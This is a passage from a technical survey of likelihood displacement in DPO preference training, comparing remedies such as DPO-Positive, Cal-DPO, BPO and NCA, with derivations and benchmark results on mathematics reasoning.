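The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so other texts must have gained what these two lost. The amount is negligible, but because the model computes every probability from the same parameters, a change that makes this solution less probable may also make other correct solutions less probable. The model would then solve the problem less often.

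The lost probability can go to a rewording of the same argument, which does no harm. It can also go to another wrong solution or to text that isn't a solution at all, like the unseen third answer in Xu and colleagues' minimal example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, which makes harmful displacement a greater concern there than in chat.

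### Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Smaug* (2024), named after the models they trained. They argued that the risk is greatest for pairs with a small edit distance, where changing a few tokens turns one solution into the other. Such pairs arise naturally in mathematics. In the failed trigonometry solution described earlier, the model added three numbers and got 8 instead of 9, so a correct version would differ by only a few tokens.

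In the simplest case, two solutions differ in a single token, "9" in the chosen solution and "8" in the rejected one. DPO's upward and downward pushes on the probability of the shared opening cancel. At the differing token, DPO makes "9" more probable and "8" less probable, as intended.

The damage happens in the text that follows, where the two solutions have the same tokens again but in different contexts. Let $t$ be one of these tokens, with probability $p_w$ after the correct step and $p_l$ after the wrong one. A language model first gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Raising the log-probability of $t$ pushes its logit up with a force of $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. Because the two contexts are almost identical, a change to the logits in one largely carries over to the other. If it carries over completely,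 the net push on the logit of $t$ is proportional to

$$(1 - p_w) - (1 - p_l) = p_l - p_w.$$

A model that has learned from correct solutions usually predicts the next token better after a correct step than after a wrong one. Then $p_w$ is larger than $p_l$, so the net push is downward (−0.3 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, for example). DPO therefore lowers the probability of tokens that the model had predicted well.

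The gain at the differing token may be too small to offset the losses at later tokens. If "9" starts with a probability of 0.5, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.69, while a drop of 0.05 at each of 40 later tokens lowers the solution's log-probability by 2. The chosen solution then becomes less probable overall, even though training has corrected the one token that was wrong.

This applies best when the dataset builder makes each pair by inserting an error into a correct solution and leaving the rest unchanged. It applies less to solutions that a model samples independently, because their wording often diverges within a sentence or two and they share few identical stretches after that.

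### The DPO-Positive loss

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen solution is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(m - \beta\lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The first term, $m$, is the ordinary DPO margin. The logarithm measures how far the chosen solution's probability has fallen below its starting value. If the probability has risen, the logarithm is negative, the maximum is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

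In the example above, the chosen solution's log-probability fell by 10. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 10 = 5, which turns the margin of 3 into −2. The loss is then 2.13 instead of 0.049, so the pair still has a large weight in training. As long as the chosen solution is below its starting point, a change in its log-probability affects the margin $1 + \lambda$ times as much as an equal change for the rejected solution. The penalty can still allow the chosen solution to become less probable. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss falls below its starting value if the rejected solution's log-probability falls more than six times as far as the chosen one's.

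Other remedies include NCA and an added NLL term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen solution.

### Unequal gradients

Edit distance explains why certain pairs are risky, but chosen answers also lose probability in datasets where the two answers look quite different. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, looked for the cause in the loss itself. They write $x_1$ for the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected answer. The DPO loss for a pair is then

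$$-\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta},$$

and its derivatives with respect to the two ratios have relative size

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

This fraction is below 1 once the chosen answer has become more probable and the rejected one less probable. If the chosen log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one has fallen by 3, the loss is about 150 times as sensitive to a small change in $x_2$ as to an equal change in $x_1$. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers faster than to produce good ones. They add that the imbalance depends on the two probabilities after SFT.

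At best, this explains why the chosen answer's probability rises slowly, because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ always acts to raise it. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments. The imbalance also depends on measuring change in probabilities. The DPO gradient shows that the two pushes are exactly equal in log-probabilities. Explaining an actual fall requires describing how a push on one text affects another.

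### When a fall is to be expected

One argument predicts a fall without any interaction between the two answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a derivation that connects the fall to the KL divergence. For answers sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big] \le 0.$$

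Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own samples. If SFT on chosen answers has made the reference model produce answers just like them, the average log-probability of the chosen answers must also fall, whether the change is good or bad. However, the derivation's conclusion that DPO always lowers the chosen answer's probability is too strong. Chosen answers are usually selected from the samples, and those selected can become more probable while the rest become less so. Razin and colleagues found subsets of preference data on which chosen answers did become more probable.

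The argument does fit one observation, that the fall is steeper when the model has had more SFT before DPO. Ren and Sutherland (2024) confirmed this earlier finding in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

### Similar internal representations

Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred answer's probability can fall even when the answers are single tokens and the training set is a single prompt. In each run, the prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted towards "No" and "Never".

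Their explanation is geometric. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector $h$, and it stores a vector $W_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary. The logit of $v$ is the inner product of the two. With one-token answers, the DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token $v$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle.$$

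"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including much of the negative meaning. What remains can point more towards "Yes" than towards "No".

For longer answers, the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

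$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

and their theory predicts a larger fall for pairs with a higher score. They tested this on UltraFeedback by training models on separate subsets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. The order of the subsets matched the size of the fall exactly. On pairs with low scores, the chosen answers became more probable.

When Razin and colleagues ran the same test on subsets selected by edit distance, the chosen answers became more probable in almost all of them, and the few decreases were small. This is evidence against edit distance as a general explanation for why chosen answers become less probable. It is weaker evidence against Pal and colleagues' special case, because the general answers paired in UltraFeedback probably seldom differ by only a few tokens.

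Razin and colleagues also produced a harmful fall in probability in a realistic setting. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs for the models they tested, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate, and by more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

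Pairs built with an answer checker never contain two correct solutions, which would be the closest equivalent of a pair of refusals. But a correct and an incorrect solution can share most of their reasoning, and their hidden vectors may be similar even if the wording differs. Razin and colleagues did not test mathematical solutions, and they note that DPO's success in general instruction following suggests that the fall in probability is often benign.

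### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's explanation concerns the rejected answer's own probability. Suppose the next token has four options with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. In a softmax model, a downward step on one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability. With a step of size 1, the probabilities change as follows:

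| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 80% | 89.0% |
| Second | 15% | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected option had a probability of only 1%, so most of the 9 percentage points that the most probable option gained came from two options that the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the distribution has a sharp peak. Both conditions are common when the answers in a dataset come from another model or from people.

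The upward push on the chosen answer can offset the squeezing effect where both answers share a context, because the squeezing parts of the two pushes cancel. Once the answers diverge, the rejected answer receives only a downward push, and the squeezing can spread to similar contexts, including those in the chosen answer.

Ren and Sutherland checked the prediction on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with general preference data. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less probable. At each position in the chosen answer, they also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The lost probability was thus going to the tokens that were already most likely, good or bad. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat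 phrases after DPO.

Their fix is to include the rejected answers in SFT before DPO begins, so that they are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons against the usual procedure. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The theory also implies that pairs sampled from the current model are safer, since a model rarely samples answers to which it assigns very low probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces the effect to logit directions in which the loss has high curvature.

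The explanations lead to different precautions. In Pal and colleagues' argument and in the work behind the CHES score, the problem comes from similarity within the pair, in wording or in hidden vectors, so the precaution is to use more distinct pairs. In Ren and Sutherland's account, the two answers need not be similar, and the precaution is to use rejected answers that the model could plausibly have written.

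### Cal-DPO

DPO-Positive responds only after the chosen solution has fallen. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, instead give each answer a target. Writing $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the changes in log-probability since the start of training, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \left(\Delta_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

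The first term is the DPO loss without $\beta$. The second pulls the chosen answer's log-probability toward a fixed increase, and the third pulls the rejected answer's toward an equal decrease. With $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are +5 and −5, so the chosen answer should become about 150 times as probable. In the example at the start, where the changes were −10 and −40, the squared terms are 225 and 1,225, while the first term is practically zero. The squared terms penalise the chosen answer for falling at all and the rejected answer for falling too far.

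Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an SFT chat model, on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers fell below zero, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 28.1% to 21.8%. With Cal-DPO, that reward rose and accuracy reached 34.9%. On MATH, all versions of the model scored between 1.2% and 2.5%, too low for a useful comparison.

These results fit the idea that the fall in the chosen answer's probability damages mathematical ability, except for one baseline, SLiC. It uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size. As Xiao and colleagues define it, SLiC's loss depends only on the margin, like DPO's, and has no term to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. SLiC still scored 33.7% on GSM8K, within typical statistical error of Cal-DPO's score. The training data also consisted of general answers, so the experiment did not test training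 on pairs of mathematical solutions.

### BPO and the comparison on mathematical pairs

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, compared the remedies on mathematical pairs. Their own proposal, Balanced Preference Optimization, replaces the DPO margin with the smaller of two quantities:

$$\min\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w),\; -\alpha\, \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the rejected solution's implicit reward should fall relative to the chosen one's rise. If the implicit rewards are −1 for the chosen solution and −4 for the rejected one, and $\alpha = 1$, the two quantities are −1 and 4. The smaller is −1, which gives a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.049 for DPO. The gradient then acts only on the chosen solution until the first quantity reaches the second.

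Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that it is harder to make a chosen solution more probable than to make a rejected one less probable. Making a rejected solution less probable only requires making any other token more likely, while making a chosen solution more probable requires making the right token more likely at every step.

For the main experiment, they sampled eight solutions to each of the 57,000 mathematics problems in a public collection and used an answer checker to form at most one pair per problem. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, for two passes. They tested it on AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 (an easier contest than AIME), and two sets of harder problems, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. IPO, one of the baselines, uses a squared loss that pulls the margin towards a fixed target. The last column below is the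 average without AIME.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | Average of five | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.3 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 37.9 |
| SFT | 20.0 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 49.6 |
| SLiC | 10.0 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 49.7 |
| IPO | 10.0 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 20.0 | 24.3 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 23.3 | 30.9 | 44.9 | 50.3 |
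| BPO | 30.0 | 31.2 | 46.7 | 50.8 |

Averaged over the five benchmarks, the three methods that keep the chosen solution's probability from falling score highest among the preference methods. Their lead comes almost entirely from AIME. BPO solved nine of the 30 AIME problems and DPO solved two, and that seven-problem difference accounts for 4.7 of the 5.7 points between their averages. Without AIME, IPO comes first, and all the trained models are within two points of each other. On Minerva Math, DPO, SLiC and IPO instead score well above those three methods.

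The choice of loss function also helped BPO, which scored 46.7% with SLiC's hinge loss and 44.5% with DPO's logistic loss. The latter score is 3.5 points above DPO's. The 11.7-point gain in the abstract is relative to the model without further training.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Sun and colleagues compared only DPO, which averaged 18.8%, and BPO, which averaged 28.9%. More than half of the difference comes from AMC 2023, where DPO scored 12.5% and BPO scored 40.0%. They give no score for the Llama model before training, so it is unclear whether DPO harmed it or helped it less than BPO did. BPO also beat DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, by 38.3% to 28.2%, and on the instruction-tuned 7B version, by 48.8% to 42.8%.

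All four models solved more AIME problems when trained with BPO than with DPO, 23 against 7 in total. The combined result is more convincing than the result for any one model. DPO may therefore be particularly harmful on hard contest problems, even when it improves the average.

### Whether the fall causes the lower accuracy

In Sun and colleagues' training curves, the chosen reward falls with every loss that depends on the ordinary margin and rises with the balanced one. It also falls under DPO in the reward curves of Eurus, a family of reasoning models from 2024. Yet DPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 35.0% to 41.0% even though the chosen solutions became less probable.

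Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They measured how much each token's log-probability changed after DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop within an answer was typically around 10. So a single token can account for a fall as large as the one in the example at the start of this section, while the rest of the answer stays almost as likely as before. When this happens, the chosen answer's total log-probability is a poor measure of what the model has lost.

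Im and colleagues also tested remedies on chat and on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but not on mathematics. On the Llama model, DPO lowered the average benchmark score by 3.3 points, while DPO-Positive, which holds up the chosen answer's probability, raised it by 1.4. The order was reversed in chat, where the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.7% for DPO, 18.8% for the original model and 15.9% for DPO-Positive.

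*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) studies DPO with an added SFT term that largely prevents the chosen answers from losing probability. The trained models still got worse at tasks outside the training target, so a falling chosen probability cannot be the only cause of such losses. The experiment did not include DPO without the SFT term, so its results don't measure how much harm a fall would have added.

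Weakening the push on rejected solutions has had little effect on mathematics scores. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested a version of DPO with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for the chosen answer and 0.08 for the rejected one, and four mathematics scores rose by 0.1 to 1 point. This is a mild change to the loss. A stronger one might have more effect, but it could also lose a benefit of DPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of rejected answers may be part of why DPO carries over to new tasks better than SFT.

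This fall in probability can be prevented. In a summarization test with Llama 3 8B Instruct, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examined the chosen answers that had lost probability in the first pass over the data. Under DPO, 99.99% of them lost more in the second pass, compared with 10.9% under SquareDPO, a variant that replaces the KL divergence with another measure.

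It is less certain that such variants also make better models. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. In mathematics, most remedies also make the model imitate correct solutions more strongly, which helps by itself. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, plain SFT averaged 44.4%, above Cal-DPO and half a point below DPO-Positive. The gains of these two methods over DPO could therefore come as much from imitation as from preventing correct solutions from becoming less probable.

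## Noise-contrastive alignment: the derivation and its first test on mathematics

DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and BPO all modify the DPO loss so that the chosen solution does not lose probability. NCA instead comes from an older problem in statistics, that of learning the absolute probability of each observation. Chen and colleagues derived it alongside InfoNCA, which contains DPO as a special case. The two derivations differ at a single step, which determines whether the chosen solution can lose probability without raising the loss.

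### Telling data from noise

Many statistical models give every possible observation a positive score instead of a probability. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns it into a probability, but that sum is often impossible to compute, like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO. Ordinary maximum likelihood cannot learn the scale of the scores as an extra parameter, because multiplying every score by a larger number always makes the data look more probable.

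Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed a way round this. They mix the data with artificial noise from a known distribution and train the model to tell which samples are data. Let $p_d$ be the unknown distribution of the data, $p_n$ that of the noise and $p_m$ the model. With equal amounts of data and noise, the model's estimate that a sample $u$ is data is

$$h(u) = \frac{p_m(u)}{p_m(u) + p_n(u)} = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_m(u)}{p_n(u)}\right),$$

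and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim p_d}\big[\log h(u)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p_n}\big[\log(1 - h(u))\big].$$

The best estimate of the probability that a point came from the data is $p_d/(p_d + p_n)$, which the model gives only if $p_m = p_d$. For example, if a value is three times as common in the data as in the noise, the best estimate is 75%. Since the noise distribution is known, that estimate determines the value's probability in the data.

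The objective now determines the scale, because the second term penalises a model that overstates every probability and so classifies too much noise as data. In their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that the maximum lies at the true distribution without any constraint on the scale, provided that the noise can produce everything the data can. They also advised choosing noise that resembles the data, because if the two are very different, the classification may be so easy that the model learns little about the data's structure.

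InfoNCE is a variant with several candidates. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used it to train networks on speech, images and text by having them recognise what comes later in a signal. The network sees $N$ candidates, one of which really follows the context $c$ while the others are random, and gives each a positive score $f$. The loss is

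$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(u_{\mathrm{true}}, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(u_j, c)}\right].$$

By Bayes' rule, the best score is proportional to $p(u \mid c)/p(u)$, the factor by which the context multiplies the candidate's probability. Doubling every score for a given context leaves the loss unchanged, so InfoNCE learns only how candidates compare with one another, while the original method also learns how probable each one is.

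### InfoNCA and DPO

Chen and colleagues apply these ideas to the ideal model of RLHF, in which the reference model's probabilities are reweighted by the reward. They write the weight of the KL penalty as $\alpha$, which they call the reward temperature, and keep $\beta$ for the scale of the implicit reward. The ideal model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

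The ideal model plays the part of the data and the reference model that of the noise. Suppose that one of $K$ answers to a problem comes from $\pi^*$ and the rest from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The probability that answer $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}} = w_i,$$

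where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. $Z(x)$ appears in every term and cancels. The model in training makes the same guess with its implicit rewards $\hat r_i$ in place of $r_i/\alpha$.

Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, so the method takes all $K$ answers from the reference model and weights them by reward, which has the same effect on average. The weights also contain $Z(x)$, and the $K$ answers provide an estimate of it. The resulting loss is

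$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

The weights act as labels in a classification task. With four solutions, one correct with a reward of 1 and three wrong with a reward of 0, the correct solution gets a label of 0.475 and each wrong one gets 0.175 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct solution gets 0.9999. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the label of the best solution approaches 1.

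With two answers and $\alpha$ approaching zero, the labels become 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. Only one term of the sum is left:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l).$$

This is exactly the DPO loss, derived without the Bradley-Terry model. Setting the temperature to zero removes the KL penalty from the objective that defines $\pi^*$, so no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss on pairs labeled by an answer checker. At $\alpha = 1$, by contrast, two solutions with rewards of 1 and 0 would have labels of 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1.

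InfoNCA also shares DPO's weakness that all the answers can become less probable together. This can happen because adding the same number to every implicit reward leaves the loss unchanged, just as doubling every score does in InfoNCE.

### NCA: judging one answer at a time

To remove that freedom, Chen and colleagues return to the original form of noise-contrastive estimation. The model sees a single answer, which is equally likely to come from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model, and has to guess which. The true probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is

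$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha} + Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ no longer cancels, because there is no second answer to compare with. The model has to learn it as part of the implicit reward, as Gutmann and Hyvärinen's models learned their scale. Its guess is $\sigma(\hat r_\theta)$, and the same weighting of samples from the reference model gives

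$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i \log \sigma(\hat r_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma(-\hat r_i)\right].$$

The first term pushes an answer's implicit reward up with a weight that depends on its reward. The second pushes it down with the same weight, $1/K$, for every answer. Setting the derivative to zero shows where the two balance:

$$\hat r_i = \log(K w_i).$$

Answers with more than an average share of the weight end up above zero and the others below it.

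When solutions are labeled right or wrong, let $k$ of $n$ sampled solutions be correct. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the weight of each correct solution approaches $1/k$ and its implicit reward settles at $\log(n/k)$. With $\beta = 1$, training then multiplies its probability by $n/k$. A model that solved the problem in a fifth of its attempts would become five times as likely to produce each correct solution, and so would always solve the problem.

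### The pairwise loss and its two forces

For a single pair, with $\alpha$ approaching zero, the NCA loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\hat r_l).$$

The chosen solution appears twice, once with an upward push and once with a downward push at half the weight. The net upward force on its implicit reward is

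$$\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\hat r_w).$$

The force is 0.25 at the start of training, when the implicit reward is zero. It shrinks as the reward rises and reaches zero at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, where both parts equal one third. Above that point, it pushes the reward back down. The rejected solution has only a downward force, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\hat r_l)$, which starts at 0.25 and never reaches zero, so its implicit reward keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

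With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of 0.69 means that the log-probability of the chosen solution has risen by 6.9. The solution is then about 1,000 times as probable as before, which for a 100-token solution is an average increase of about 7% per token.

The next table compares the two losses on the earlier worked examples and adds a case in which the chosen solution has reached its resting point.

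| State of the pair | Chosen implicit reward | Rejected implicit reward | DPO loss | NCA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.474 | 1.274 |
| Both fall a little | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.474 | 1.317 |
| Both fall a lot | −1 | −4 | 0.049 | 1.479 |
| Chosen at its resting point | 0.69 | −4 | 0.009 | 0.964 |

In the fourth row, the DPO loss is close to zero, but the NCA loss is higher than at the start. DPO now pushes each of the two solutions with a force of only 0.047. NCA pushes the chosen one up with a force of 0.597 and the rejected one down with 0.009, so nearly all of its force goes into restoring the correct solution's likelihood.

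The third row shows that NCA's protection has limits. Both solutions have become less probable, yet the loss is below its starting value because the fall of the rejected solution reduces it more than the fall of the chosen one raises it. Once the chosen solution's implicit reward drops below about −0.85, no fall of the rejected one can bring the loss back to its starting value. The two solutions also share the same parameters, so pushing the rejected one down can still lower the chosen one for a while, as in the experiments on similar answers. But under NCA, the force pushing the chosen solution back up grows as that solution falls, whereas under DPO it fades as the margin widens.

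### Where the guarantee stops

Chen and colleagues prove that a model with unlimited capacity, trained with the NCA loss on unlimited data, becomes $\pi^*$. The proof defines the implicit reward as the plain log-ratio, so $\beta$ has to be 1. In their experiments, they set $\beta$ to 0.1 for mathematics and to 0.01 by default for chat.

This matters more for NCA than for InfoNCA. InfoNCA fixes only the differences between implicit rewards, so a smaller $\beta$ just reweights the reference model more sharply. NCA fixes the rewards themselves, and the resulting probabilities may not add up to one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in half of its attempts. The loss is lowest when every correct solution has an implicit reward of $\log 2$. With $\beta = 1$, each correct solution becomes twice as probable, and their total probability is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, each would have to become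 1,024 times as probable, and their total probability would be 512, which is impossible.

In practice, training never reaches this limit directly. It uses only a few of the countless correct solutions, and each of those can become a thousand times as probable without taking up a noticeable share of the total probability. But training is then no longer approaching $\pi^*$, and the theorem is no reason to prefer NCA.

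Pairing causes a second mismatch. A pair always holds one right and one wrong solution, so the pairwise loss treats every problem as if the model solves it half the time. If the model actually solves a problem in a fifth of its attempts, the target implicit reward for a correct solution is $\log 2$ under the pairwise loss but $\log 5$ under the loss for the full set of samples.

### Chat answers with scores

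Chen and colleagues first tested InfoNCA and NCA on general chat. They trained a chat version of the open model Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 scored on a ten-point scale. InfoNCA and NCA used all four answers, while DPO used the best answer and one of the others chosen at random. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the model scored 6.45 before this training, 7.34 after DPO, 7.52 after NCA and 7.63 after InfoNCA. Human judges also preferred both new methods to DPO, with win rates of 59.4% for NCA and 56.9% for InfoNCA. On AlpacaEval, though, NCA was no better than DPO.

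Most of the benefit seems to come from the additional answers. When the researchers kept the best answer and increased the number of answers from two to four, InfoNCA's MT-Bench score rose from 7.38 to 7.63 and NCA's from 7.32 to 7.52. The size of the scores can't have mattered much, because at the default $\alpha$ of 0.01 even a lead of half a point gives the best answer nearly all the weight in the label.

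Giving DPO the same four answers did not reliably help. Pairing the best answer with each of the other three lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.22, although human judges preferred the resulting model to ordinary DPO in 58.1% of comparisons. Using all six possible pairs gave a score of 7.38 but a human win rate of only 48.1%.

Both new methods needed the reference model. When the implicit reward was computed from the trained model's log-probability alone, InfoNCA scored 4.65 and NCA 5.82, both below the starting model's score. Adding an SFT term recovered most of the drop, raising InfoNCA to 7.15 and NCA to 6.88.

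### The test on UltraInteract

For mathematics and code, Chen and colleagues used UltraInteract, a collection of about 220,000 pairs of answers to reasoning problems, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. With only two answers per problem, InfoNCA is the same as DPO, so the test compared DPO with pairwise NCA.

They trained the Mistral 7B chat model from the previous experiment, without first fine-tuning it on UltraInteract, and Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, which they first fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct answers. In the preference stage, they trained both models for one pass over the UltraInteract pairs mixed with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

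The eight tests cover general reasoning (Big-Bench Hard), code (LeetCode and HumanEval) and mathematics. Among the mathematics tests, GSM-Plus has altered GSM8K problems, TheoremQA has university-level questions, and SVAMP and ASDiv have simple word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8x7B, SFT | 8x7B, DPO | 8x7B, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
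| Big-Bench Hard | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
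| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the larger model, DPO lowered six of the eight scores and the average by 6.2 points. The model became worse even at simple word problems, where it had been right more than 85% of the time. NCA raised the average by 1.6 points.

The harm from DPO is much better established than the benefit from NCA. If the MATH scores come from the usual 5,000 test problems, two scores near 40% would differ by about 1 point by chance. DPO's drop of 4.8 points is far larger than that, while NCA's gain of 1.5 is only slightly larger. Averaged over the five mathematics tests, the larger model scored 59.4% after SFT, 52.2% after DPO and 60.7% after NCA, so NCA mainly avoided the damage that DPO did.

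### The gain on the 7B model

NCA's gain on the 7B model is much larger, at 11.2 points over SFT and 10.2 over DPO, but SVAMP and ASDiv account for 86% of the improvement over SFT. Without those two tests, the averages are 22.3% for SFT, 20.7% for DPO and 24.3% for NCA.

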